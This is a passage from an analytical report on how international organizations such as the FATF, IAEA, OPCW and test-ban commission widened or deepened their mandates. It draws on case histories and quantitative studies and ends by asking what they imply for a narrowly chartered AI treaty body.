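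The FATF has corrected the standard more than once. In June 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits as a whole are particularly vulnerable, and told governments to concentrate on the organizations at risk. In 2021 it began a study of the unintended consequences of its standards, including the targeting of non-profits. In November 2023 it revised the standard again, so that measures out of proportion to the risk now violate it. The first correction took almost fifteen years and didn't prevent the Turkish law, which came four years later. The 2023 change has a better chance of preventing such laws because evaluators can now mark a government down for doing too much.

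### From one year to no end date

The FATF began with a one-year mandate. In 1990 the G7 asked it to continue for a second year to see whether members were applying the recommendations. In 1991 members agreed on five more years, with a review partway through, and decided to stay informal to avoid a rigid bureaucracy. After the review, finished in 1994, they concluded unanimously that the work was far from complete and continued it until 1999. The mandate was renewed from 1999 to 2004 because finance had become global and ministers wanted the standards to reach every continent, according to USINFO's *Ministerial Meeting Statement on Money Laundering*.

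In May 2004, shortly before ministers met to discuss the FATF's next term, its secretariat announced that the body did not have an unlimited life span and would continue only if governments agreed it was necessary. BFSB's *FATF Under Review* (2004), a notice from the Bahamas' financial services industry body, reported the statement. The ministers then renewed the FATF for eight years, its longest term so far. They pointed to its work on terrorist financing and wanted to "ensure stability and continuity", according to BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004). They also allowed for a mid-term review of whether the FATF was concentrating on the right issues.

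That review widened the mandate. In 2008 ministers told the FATF to respond to new threats to the financial system, including some outside its core work, and this added proliferation financing to its mandate. Börekci Şahan cites a scholar who considers this the greatest expansion in the FATF's history. Ministers had planned the review to keep the body focused, but it also gave the G7 a convenient deadline for asking the FATF to do more.

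In April 2012 ministers renewed the mandate until 31 December 2020. The new text let the FATF take on "any new tasks agreed by its Members" within the mandate, provided that it had something particular to add and did not duplicate work done elsewhere. The 2019 text keeps this clause.

Ministers made the mandate open-ended on 12 April 2019. They said that the FATF had "evolved from a temporary forum to a sustained public and political commitment", and described the threats it deals with as enduring. The argument for every earlier renewal had been that the job was unfinished, but ministers now argued that it could not be finished. That is reasonable, because people will launder money for as long as crime is profitable. In place of the end date, ministers agreed to meet every two years and review the mandate as necessary. A speech to ministers published by the FATF had proposed meeting only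 every four years.

A review of this kind puts the burden on whoever wants change, because the FATF would no longer end if ministers did nothing. In April 2026 ministers agreed to put particular effort into fraud, according to Lokmat Times' *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through coordinated action* (2026). Fraud has long been a source of laundered money, so this is more a change of emphasis than a new subject. But Börekci Şahan warns that a body that spreads its attention over terrorism, weapons, corruption and global security may lose sight of the basics of fighting illicit finance.

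### A treaty that did expire

The European Coal and Steel Community had a sunset clause that took effect. Its six members pooled their coal and steel industries partly so that neither France nor West Germany could secretly arm against the other. Their treaty came into force in July 1952 for a term of fifty years.

The Community stopped being a separate institution in practice long before the fifty years were up. In 1967 its executive, the High Authority, merged with the executives of two newer communities to form the single European Commission. By 1991 the Commission favoured letting the treaty run out on schedule. War between the members had become almost unthinkable, and the general rules of the European Community could cover coal and steel like other industries.

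The treaty expired on 23 July 2002, closing the European Coal and Steel Community, but the European Community carried on its work. That same day, ministers adopted a regulation that let governments keep subsidizing coal mines under certain conditions. The remaining funds, about €1.6 billion, went to the European Community, which uses the income for coal and steel research.

Extending the Coal and Steel treaty would have been harder than extending the FATF. All fifteen countries that then belonged to the European Union would have had to agree to an amendment and ratify it. To extend the FATF, ministers only had to endorse a document that their own officials had written. The FATF's members could also abolish its time limit by the same procedure.

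They also differed in whether another body was ready to take over the work. The Commission was ready to take over coal and steel, and its officials had been running the Coal and Steel Community for decades, so nobody had to defend a job or a policy. The FATF had no obvious successor. If governments had let it lapse in 2004, less than three years after September 11, they would have had to explain why they were giving up their main tool against terrorist financing.

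The FATF's deadlines made ministers review its mandate every few years, and they used the reviews to add subjects. The Security Council's committee on resolution 1540 has also been extended repeatedly. In neither case did a sunset clause end, or even narrow, work that governments still wanted done. The evidence is thin, however, because few international organizations have an end date and full dissolution is rare, according to the literature Batkova reviews.

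Governments could write a stricter clause that requires parliaments to ratify each renewal, or one that lets a renewal continue the existing tasks but not add to them. The first option has a serious drawback, because an agreement can lapse while it is still needed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 while both still had thousands of warheads. Anyone proposing an end date for an AI agreement has to weigh the danger of such a lapse against the FATF's experience, in which renewal was so easy that the end date restrained very little.

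## Nuclear, chemical and test-ban inspectorates

Arms-control inspectorates have mostly kept to their original subject and acquired more intrusive ways of checking it, whereas the FATF grew mainly by taking on new kinds of crime. The inspectorates are therefore the clearest examples of deepening. They are also the closest counterparts to a catastrophe-only AI body, because governments created them to deal with weapons that can kill on a very large scale.

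### Counting nuclear material

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to check that countries did not turn the help they received into weapons. The Agency as a whole was therefore never a minimal institution. Some proposals for an "IAEA for AI", such as Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), copy both jobs. The IAEA's narrow part is safeguards, its term for its inspections and the accounting behind them.

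The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member except the five recognized nuclear powers to accept safeguards. The treaty gives these safeguards the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that states do not divert nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. In 1971 governments settled on a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, and nearly all the states required to accept safeguards have since signed a version of it.

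The system works like bookkeeping. A state declares all its nuclear material and reports every change in the stock. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the state's records, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, in time for other governments to react. The Agency sets this quantity at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

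West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries wanted cheap inspections and worried about industrial espionage. The agreement therefore confines routine inspections to "strategic points" that the Agency and the state choose in advance, normally places where declared material is held or passes through. The Agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but before the 1990s it never did so to look for hidden material.

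### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and gave inspectors much wider rights to search. They discovered that Iraq had employed thousands of people in a secret effort to enrich uranium, partly with large electromagnetic separators, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

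The bookkeeping had worked as designed. Inspectors could tell whether a declaration was correct but not whether it was complete, and Iraq had simply left its enrichment programme out. (Iraq also planned a diversion of the kind that safeguards were meant to catch. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it prepared to extract bomb material from reactor fuel under safeguards, but the war interrupted the work.)

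The Agency first tried the powers it already had. In February 1992 its 35-member Board of Governors reaffirmed that inspectors could demand special inspections at undeclared places. A year later the Agency demanded one in North Korea. Samples suggested that the government had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board could only report the case to the Security Council.

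Lawyers still disagree about how much authority the older agreement gives the Agency. The American scholar Daniel Joyner argues that this authority covers only material a state has declared. The Agency answers that states accepted safeguards on "all" their nuclear material in peaceful activities, so it has to check whether they have declared everything.

### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the Agency's staff began sorting possible reforms into those that existing agreements already allowed and those that needed new consent. Environmental sampling fell partly into the first group, because inspectors could start it at once in places they already had the right to visit. They wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away completely.

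The reforms that needed consent went into a second model text, the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. Its first requirement is wider declarations than those under INFCIRC/153, which mainly covers nuclear material and the plants that handle it. A state must also report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when the researchers use no nuclear material, and the factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges. It reports exports of specialized equipment, describes every building on a nuclear site and outlines its nuclear plans for the next ten years. To repeat what Iraq did, a government would have to keep several of these declarations false at once, and the Agency could compare them with one another and with other countries' export records.

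The protocol also lets inspectors go to any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for another inspection. They can visit declared mines and factories to settle a question or an inconsistency. The protocol extended sampling well beyond the places inspectors already visited by letting them ask to take samples at places the state has not declared. A government that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way.

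Governments also set limits on the Agency. It may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". States can cover up sensitive equipment before inspectors arrive. The Agency needs separate approval from the Board to sample across whole regions for plants at unknown locations, and the Board has never given it.

The protocol is an almost pure case of deepening. Inspectors are still checking whether a state is making nuclear weapons, but they can now visit a private workshop that has never handled uranium. The Agency has also widened its work, but on the promotional side. Since 2020 it has started programmes that use nuclear techniques against plastic pollution, diseases that spread from animals, and cancer in poor countries. None of these gave its safeguards inspectors anything new to inspect.

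Above all, the protocol binds only states that accept it. Each government signs its own version, and parliaments often have to ratify it. More than 140 states now have one in force, but this has taken decades. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015) records only two more entering into force that year. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to accept one. Iran signed in December 2003 and applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran applied it again from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with six world powers, until February 2021. Because Iran has never ratified the protocol, the Agency lost the extra access twice, both times when relations were getting worse and the Agency needed the access most.

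Two incentives have encouraged states to sign the protocol. First, a state with only the older agreement can get a finding that its declared material stayed in peaceful use, while a state with the protocol can get the stronger finding that all its material did, and fewer routine inspections as a result. Second, in 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, made the protocol a normal condition for selling enrichment technology, with an alternative that suited Argentina and Brazil. This put pressure on buyers of that technology, but states that did without it could still refuse the protocol.

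### The state-level concept

The Agency made its next change without ratification. Under the traditional approach, inspectors planned their work facility by facility, so two countries with identical reactors could expect about the same number of visits. From the early 2000s the staff developed what they came to call the state-level concept. They look at a country as a whole, work out how it could obtain bomb material, and concentrate on the most likely routes. They use everything the Agency knows, including commercial satellite images and information from other governments.

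Many governments had trouble following what was happening. The Carnegie Endowment (2014), an American research institute, reported that some could not tell whether "information-driven safeguards", "integrated safeguards" and the state-level concept were the same thing. Some also suspected that the Agency's unusually deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use everywhere. In 2012 member states asked for an explanation, and the Agency's director general responded with *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013).

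The report made the dispute worse. Laura Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the Agency and the main drafter of the Additional Protocol, describes the reaction as "decidedly vitriolic" in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. She adds that some states used the occasion to question measures that the Agency had been using since the early 1990s.

Russia led the objections. Its representative, Berdennikov, told an IAEA symposium in 2014 that the concept had some advantages, such as saving scarce resources, but made safeguards "prone to politicization". If the number of inspections depended on a judgement about the country, Russia wanted assurance that the judgement rested on technical facts, not prejudice, and that the Agency would not reward political loyalty. The worry had some basis, because much of the information that governments pass to the Agency comes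 from the intelligence services of a few Western countries, and a government under suspicion cannot easily test it.

In its reply of August 2014, the IAEA (2014) said it was applying the concept within the existing legal framework. It assured members that the concept created no new rights or duties and would not be used to gain the Additional Protocol's access in states that had not accepted the protocol. The debate continued that September at the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, where Brazil proposed an extra paragraph on the concept (IAEA, 2014). The final resolution welcomed the assurances, and the Agency continued to apply the concept.

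The Agency was right about the law, because a state without the protocol can still keep inspectors out of its workshops, but Russia was right that the staff had gained discretion. How often inspectors visit a country, and what they look at, now depends more on the staff's assessment of that country than on a formula governments could check. American and Russian experts who later studied the problem together (Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, *IAEA Safeguards*) agreed that the concept had made it harder for the Agency to reach its conclusions, and that the Agency needed to master how it made decisions and handled information.

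### Naming the attackers in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. For twenty years it mainly watched countries destroy their stockpiles and inspected chemical plants. After reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, it sent a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them.

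Members first gave that second task to a separate body. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigative team of the OPCW and the UN, which blamed the Syrian armed forces for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension in the autumn of 2017, and the team's mandate ended that November. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director general, recalled in *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that the team had not yet investigated several important cases.

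Governments that wanted the work to continue turned to a forum where Russia had no veto. Eleven of them called a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, in which every OPCW member has a vote. Britain wrote the main proposal, partly because it blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018.

On 27 June 2018 the proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, after members had defeated five amendments, as the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, a review of that year, counts 26 abstentions. The Convention requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count, so the supporters had 77%. Had abstentions counted, they would have had 62% and lost. The 82 supporters were also fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members. The opposition extended beyond Syria's close allies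 to India, South Africa and the Philippines.

The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) directed the staff to put arrangements in place "to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria. It went much less far for other countries, allowing the director general to lend experts to a government that is investigating an attack on its own territory and asks for help.

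### Was the decision ultra vires?

Russia's delegation called the decision illegitimate. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), its head argued that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame, that only an amendment under Article XV of the Convention could create one, and that the job belonged to the Security Council. He also objected to new obligations that states "had not undertaken themselves" on signing. Under Article XV, an amendment fails if a single member votes against it at the amendment conference. Russia could therefore block both of the routes it considered lawful.

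The legal scholar Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, also concludes that the decision was ultra vires, but on narrower grounds. He accepts that the Convention describes the OPCW's tasks broadly and that naming attackers may not be inherently outside them. He mainly objects that the Conference gave the task to the wrong organ. Under the Convention, the staff assist the member states' organs and must take any doubts about a country's compliance to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 members. The 2018 decision sent the matter back to the staff. He adds that verification checks whether a country has declared its weapons truthfully, whereas attribution concerns its conduct in a war. He cites the World Health Organization case to argue that the two-thirds vote could not fix these defects.

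The defenders rely on Article VIII of the Convention, which lets the Conference decide any matter related to the Convention, review compliance and act to promote the Convention's purpose. It requires the staff to carry out functions the Conference delegates to them. Since the Convention bans the use of chemical weapons, the defenders consider who used them a question of compliance. The decision also cites a paragraph in the Convention's verification annex that requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything they find that might help identify the origin of the weapons.

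That paragraph is the best reply to Orakhelashvili, because it shows that the original treaty already provided for inspectors to investigate attacks and report clues about where the weapons came from. It doesn't settle the argument, since reporting a telltale impurity in a sample is much less than naming the air force responsible. Members could have asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion, with the UN General Assembly's permission, but they have not.

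The dispute moved to the budget. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a 2019 budget that would pay for the new work. Approval required 28 votes, two-thirds of all Council members, so the budget failed by one vote. The full Conference passed it in November by 99 votes to 27 and rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to have a working group review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision.

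### What the investigators have done

The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. According to the OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), the team could investigate only attacks in Syria that the fact-finding mission had confirmed or thought likely and that the earlier joint team had not resolved. The mission had recorded at least 39 confirmed or likely attacks since April 2014, and the joint team had assigned blame for six.

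By early 2026 the new team had issued five reports on seven attacks. Four identify the Syrian armed forces as responsible and one identifies Islamic State, according to an annual note by the OPCW (2026). The latest concerns a chlorine attack near a hospital in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, which injured 35 people whom the investigators could name and affected dozens more. In January, the OPCW (2026) reported that the investigators had reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the gas cylinder.

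The team is not a court and cannot rule on individual guilt, make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention or compel anyone to hand over evidence. Syria's government under Bashar al-Assad refused to cooperate, although the OPCW pointed out that every member has a treaty duty to help the organisation's staff. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government accepted the team's mandate and gave it access to the country for the first time.

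The team's first report, in April 2020, still led the Executive Council to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first such sanction against any member, according to Newsday (2026). The Council restored those rights by consensus in July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision. In *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Syrian human rights advocate Abdulghany (2026) notes that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still unresolved. Members rewarded Syria's cooperation before it had met the original conditions.

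So far the OPCW's power to name attackers has not spread beyond Syria. Some members would like it to apply everywhere, and the 2018 decision includes "universal attribution" as a goal. But in November 2025 Arias told members that a general power had been "out of the question" in 2018, and that any new team for another country would need its own decision. The nearest thing to an expansion is the Office of Special Missions, which has coordinated the Syrian work since June 2025. OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) describes the office's activities as covering Syria "and beyond". Russia still rejects the whole arrangement, and its envoy repeated the ultra vires objection in *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization's credibility*, published by the state news agency TASS.

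A voluntary fund pays for part of the Syrian missions. By March 2026 it had received or been promised €64 million from the European Union and 28 countries, all of which had voted for the 2018 decision. Supporters of the decision are therefore paying for much of the work, but some of it is covered by the regular budget, to which Russia and other opponents also contribute.

Naming attackers deepened the OPCW's work rather than widening it, because chemical attacks were always its subject. The OPCW was more cautious than the FATF about expanding into counter-terrorism. In December 2001 its Executive Council decided that carrying out the Convention fully was "in itself a contribution to global anti-terrorist efforts". The OPCW has widened its work a little since then. It runs courses on chemical security, and its draft, non-binding advice to chemical sellers on checking their customers also covers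 ingredients for explosives and illegal drugs.

### A test-ban network that warns of tsunamis

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, currently have not. Meanwhile a preparatory commission in Vienna runs the treaty's monitoring network of 321 planned stations and 16 planned laboratories, most of which are working. The stations pick up tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

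A network that detects underground explosions also records earthquakes. On 26 December 2004 an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 220,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The test-ban commission's stations had recorded the earthquake, but the commission sent the data to member governments, not to tsunami warning centres. In March 2005 members agreed to a trial in which the commission sent data to some of these centres. In November 2006 they made the arrangement permanent for centres that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recognizes. More than a dozen countries now have agreements to receive the data. During the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the commission's radiation stations tracked the fallout, and the commission shared the results with the IAEA.

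The tsunami warnings widened the commission's work, since they have nothing to do with nuclear tests, but they gave it no new power over anyone. Its stations collect the same data as before, and a government that doesn't want the warnings need not sign up. The treaty also states that it does not restrict the exchange of data for scientific purposes, so the new use fit the text. The warnings probably help the core task too, because they give countries with little interest in nuclear testing a reason to keep paying for the stations.

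The commission's core task and its limits have stayed the same. Its staff report what the stations detect, and the treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equally clear rule about who should name an attacker, which left the majority at the OPCW free to act in 2018.

### Who agreed, and who was bound

| Change | Type | Who approved it | Effect on states that did not agree |
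|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Deepening | The IAEA's Board, then each state for itself | None in law, though exporters applied some pressure |
| State-level concept, from the early 2000s | Deepening in practice | IAEA staff, with members' acceptance afterwards | The Agency could change the pattern of their inspections within existing agreements |
| Power to name attackers in Syria, 2018 | Deepening | Two-thirds of the OPCW members voting | They share the cost, and Syria lost its vote after a finding it rejected |
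| Tsunami data, 2005 and 2006 | Widening | Members of the test-ban commission, by consensus | No new duties |

The deepening in this table harmed the states concerned, but the widening did not. A charter that only lists permitted subjects would have ruled out the tsunami warnings and allowed the other three changes.

Three of the four changes followed a disaster or a scandal, but the form they took depended on the rules for changing the mandate. The IAEA's members could offer deeper inspections as a separate agreement, which did not bind states that objected and let Iran abandon it. A separate agreement would not have helped the OPCW in 2018, because Assad's government would never have signed it. The OPCW's members could bind Syria only by a vote, and they had to vote on an interpretation of the Convention because a single opponent could defeat an amendment. That veto looks like a strong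 protection against mandate creep, but it gave a large majority a reason to expand the mandate without amending the Convention.

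## How often narrow organizations widen: evidence across many bodies

The Security Council, NATO, the IMF and the FATF are famous partly because they grew. Estimates of the risk of mandate creep based on cases like these will probably be too high, because bodies that kept to their task are rarely written about. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine, for example, still deals with shipping on one river and is rarely cited in arguments about mandate creep. Avoiding this selection bias requires listing bodies without regard to how they turned out, then counting how many widened.

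Such lists also have gaps. Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, point out that textbooks define international organizations broadly but then introduce only a few prominent ones that states founded by treaty after the Second World War. The most widely used dataset also includes only bodies with a founding treaty, although about a third of operating organizations have none. Roger and Rowan collected membership records for 217 of these informal bodies and used them to rerun three published studies. The results often differed between formal and informal bodies. None of the three studies was about mandates, but these differences are a reason for caution about applying findings on treaty bodies to an informal one like the FATF.

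### Formal scope since 1950

The Measuring International Authority project, led by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, is the most thorough attempt to follow many organizations over time. It tracked 76 bodies from 1950 to 2010. The list in Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), *MIA Dataset*, includes the UN, NATO, the IMF, the IAEA and the International Whaling Commission, as well as some bodies that failed, such as Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization. It leaves out the FATF, the OPCW and the test-ban commission. A later release extends the record of which subjects each body covers to 2017, according to the project's data page, Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2023), *International authority*.

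For each body in each year, the team used eight legal, financial and organizational indicators to decide which of 25 policy areas, such as health, trade and defence, the body was responsible for. The number of areas measures the body's formal scope. The team also searched each body's founding documents for particular words that show whether its purpose is open-ended or specified. The EU's treaties are a strong example of an open-ended agreement, or incomplete contract. They aim at "an ever closer union" and let governments, acting unanimously, adopt measures even where the treaties omit the necessary powers.

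Bodies with incomplete contracts count as general-purpose and the others as task-specific. The table's figures come from *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019), which covers all 76 bodies.

| | Task-specific | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bodies | 44 | 32 |
| Median number of member states | 110 | 10 |
| Average number of policy areas added from founding to 2010 | About 1 | 6.2 |
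| Average number of policy areas added per year | 0.022 | 0.185 |

At these rates, a general-purpose body takes on a new policy area about every five years, and a task-specific body about every 45. The second figure is the best base rate available for a narrowly chartered organization, and it is much lower than the famous cases suggest. But it is an average, and the same average would result if most bodies added no areas and a few added many.

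Changes in how a body makes decisions are much more common. Lenz (2018), in *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations*, found that about four in five of the 76 bodies had at least one between 1950 and 2010, for example when governments gave a secretariat more authority or replaced unanimity with majority voting. These reforms are distinct from changes in the subjects a body covers, and a body can widen without them. The IMF, for example, took on five new policy areas between 2018 and 2022 without changing its decision rules.

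The cases in the earlier sections are not all the same kind of organization. Lundgren (2016) gives the IAEA as an example of a task-specific body. The IMF also fits that description, since it has a worldwide membership and a defined job. NATO is harder to place, because its treaty is precise about mutual defence but looser elsewhere, and its members are relatively few and have much in common. The UN is the most extreme outlier in the data because it has an incomplete, or open-ended, contract, which states that differ so much seldom sign. Based on those differences, the statistical model estimates only a 13% chance that the UN would have one. The Security Council's flexible reading of "threat to the peace" is therefore weaker evidence about narrowly chartered bodies than its fame suggests.

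### What goes with widening

The evidence on causes comes from regressions, which estimate how one thing varies with another while holding other factors constant. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"*, use 3,203 yearly observations to compare each body with itself over time. Their main finding is that bodies with incomplete contracts add roughly one more policy area per decade than bodies with complete contracts.

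The other main factor is community, meaning how much members share a religion, culture, region, type of government and legal tradition. Its direct link to widening is weaker. Moving from near the bottom to near the top of the range goes with about two more policy areas for community, compared with nearly eight for the contract measure, which combines the type of contract with the body's age. Community also has an indirect role, because states with much in common are far more willing to sign an open-ended agreement. A global body whose members share little would normally get a precise contract, which predicts stability.

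Organizations with a trade mandate widened more than others, probably because trade affects so much else, from transport to labour rights. This is the closest the data come to a test of Haas's spillover. Widening also tended to bring more authority. After adding subjects, organizations delegated more to their staff and courts and made more decisions by majority vote, though this happened less when they became publicly controversial.

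None of this proves that a precise charter restrains anyone. Hooghe and her co-authors argue that founders choose a contract with the future in mind, so it makes little sense to treat the contract as the cause of the range of subjects a body covers. Governments write an open agreement when they want a body to grow and a tight one when they want a single job done. If so, task-specific bodies are stable partly because their members never wanted anything more, and copying their wording would not give another body members with the same wishes.

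### What job advertisements reveal

An organization's formal scope is a poor guide to what its staff do. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026), Qi Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, tried to measure directly what organizations work on in practice, using 630,500 job advertisements that 234 bodies posted between 2007 and 2024. In one 2024 advertisement, the Asian Development Bank sought an economist to support "climate-smart" farming, although governments had set up the bank to reduce poverty.

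Liu sorted 3,106 job postings by hand into 27 categories, 25 of which are the Authority project's policy areas, and trained a language model to sort the remaining postings. A posting that covers agriculture, development and trade counts as one third of a job in each. Averaging a body's postings over a quarter gives the share of its new work that goes to each subject. Personnel officers told Liu that internal rules tie staff to the duties in the advertisement. The IMF's postings also roughly matched the topics of its policy reports.

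Liu then used difference-in-differences to study what happens when a new global problem appears. This method takes the change in one group of bodies from before an event to after it and subtracts the change in a comparison group that the event should not affect. If digital work rose from 5% to 30% of staff effort in the first group and from 2% to 3% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 25 percentage points minus 1, or 24. The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the event, and Liu found that they generally had done so before it.

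For AI, the event was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu left out bodies that already worked on AI and compared the rest with 24 whose subjects are remote from it, such as an African bureau for animal health. Liu divided the exposed bodies by whether their leading state, the member with the largest economy, had begun to give AI more attention in its speeches to the UN General Assembly. The share of work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 23.7 percentage points in bodies whose leading state had done so, and Liu found no significant change in the others. Among the bodies that responded, the response was stronger when the leading state was much larger than the other big members.

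Most of the increase in the AI figure was probably in more ordinary digital work. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because the model found few postings about AI, which made up well under 1% of all work even at the end of the period. Liu also coded the United States, China and Indonesia as not having raised AI's priority, although their speeches mentioned it, because Liu judged that none was seeking general multilateral cooperation. That judgement is defensible, but it decides which group many large organizations fall into. Several of the bodies that responded, including the European Banking Authority and the European Investment Bank, belong to the EU, which was negotiating its AI Act at the time. The result held when Liu excluded the European Commission, but other EU bodies also had a new law to prepare for.

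The climate result is a second test, on a different issue and at a different date. In September 2015, as governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement, many of them gave climate change more weight in their UN speeches. Over the following year, bodies that had not worked on climate but whose leading state had made it a higher priority increased their climate focus by about 14 percentage points. Liu estimates that this amounted to about 121 extra climate staff at each of 43 bodies. Most of the climate jobs were mid-level or senior posts with longer contracts, so the hiring was more than symbolic. Again, bodies whose leading state showed no new interest did not change.

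### Contraction

Liu also measured contraction, which case studies tend to neglect. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 lowered the priority the United States gave to climate change, while the problem stayed the same. In the following year, development bodies in which the United States was the largest economy cut their climate focus by about 26 percentage points relative to bodies with other leading states. Across all US-led bodies the fall was 8.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The clear effect was limited to development bodies, which had been especially active in expanding into climate work. The IMF's retreat from climate work after 2025 looks similar.

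*Unboxing International Public Administrations*, a study of the UN system from 1998 to 2019, found that the structures of its bureaucracies shrank as well as grew. Political features of the organizations explained these changes better than features of the bureaucracies did.

In Liu's interviews with 14 people, mostly current or former staff, the initiative for new work usually came from senior officials who were trying to keep their organization relevant to its most powerful member. A former senior official of the Caribbean Development Bank said that a plan to lend more to private firms stalled because Canada was not interested, although staff and many members wanted it. Work on gender, which Canada favoured, grew. If states simply gave the orders, the money they reserve for climate work should arrive before the hiring. Liu matched the job postings to 342,812 records of such contributions,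 covering 90 bodies, and found no sign that more climate money in one year led to more climate work in the next.

This partly settles the old dispute over whether staff or powerful states are to blame. Staff make the proposals, and they choose ones that the leading state will like. Earmarked money is only a partial test of a powerful member's influence, however, because that member can also apply pressure through the general budget, the choice of senior managers or unrecorded conversations.

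### How both findings can be true

According to the Authority project, a task-specific body adds about one policy area in its lifetime. Liu found that bodies shifted a tenth or a quarter of their new work within a year or two. The two results are compatible because the project counts what states have formally assigned, while Liu counts what managers hire people to do. By the project's count, the policy areas of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO have barely changed in decades. The job postings Liu studied show WHO staff working on climate and UNESCO moving away from education, although education is still in its mandate.

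The Authority data and Liu's study also seem to conflict on the influence of powerful states. In the Authority data, having one dominant member does not reliably predict widening. But a dominant state may want a body to do more, less or something else, and over sixty years these wishes can cancel out. Liu asks the narrower question of whether a body moves towards a particular subject when its leading state does.

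Liu's measure can also make a body look broader than it is. It classifies only about 60% of the IAEA's staff work as energy, with the rest in fields such as health, environment and agriculture. Much of that other work is not creep, because promoting peaceful nuclear science was always half of the Agency's job. Using radiation to breed hardier seeds is part of that job, for example, but the model classifies it under agriculture. The measure also deals in shares, so it can show that climate work grew relative to other work, but not whether the organization as a whole was doing more.

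### Limits for predicting an AI body

The rate of one new policy area in 45 years is encouraging for a government considering a catastrophe-only AI treaty, but it comes from bodies that deal with whales, railways and the weather. Like trade, AI affects many other fields, and trade bodies widened faster. Hooghe and her co-authors expect a task-specific body to take on new subjects when its problem spreads into them.

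Their coding of contracts would also miss the weakest point of such a treaty, which is how broadly its trigger term can be read and who interprets it. For the Security Council and the IMF, those mattered more than the stated purpose. The coding records whether the purpose is specified, and "preventing AI catastrophes" might well count as specified.

Liu's results apply to organizations that took up AI as a sideline, whereas an AI body would start with it. How those organizations treated neighbouring issues is a better guide. It suggests that an AI body's staff would drift towards whatever its largest member cared about, and away again when that member lost interest. This may not hold where no member dominates. Liu's data also leave out bodies with only a handful of staff, and a minimal AI body might well be that small.

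Both studies measure widening and provide little evidence about deepening. If an AI inspectorate went from sending an annual questionnaire to placing permanent monitors inside data centres, it would still cover one subject, so the change would not appear in the count of policy areas or the job postings.

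## AI summits, safety institutes and UN bodies since 2023

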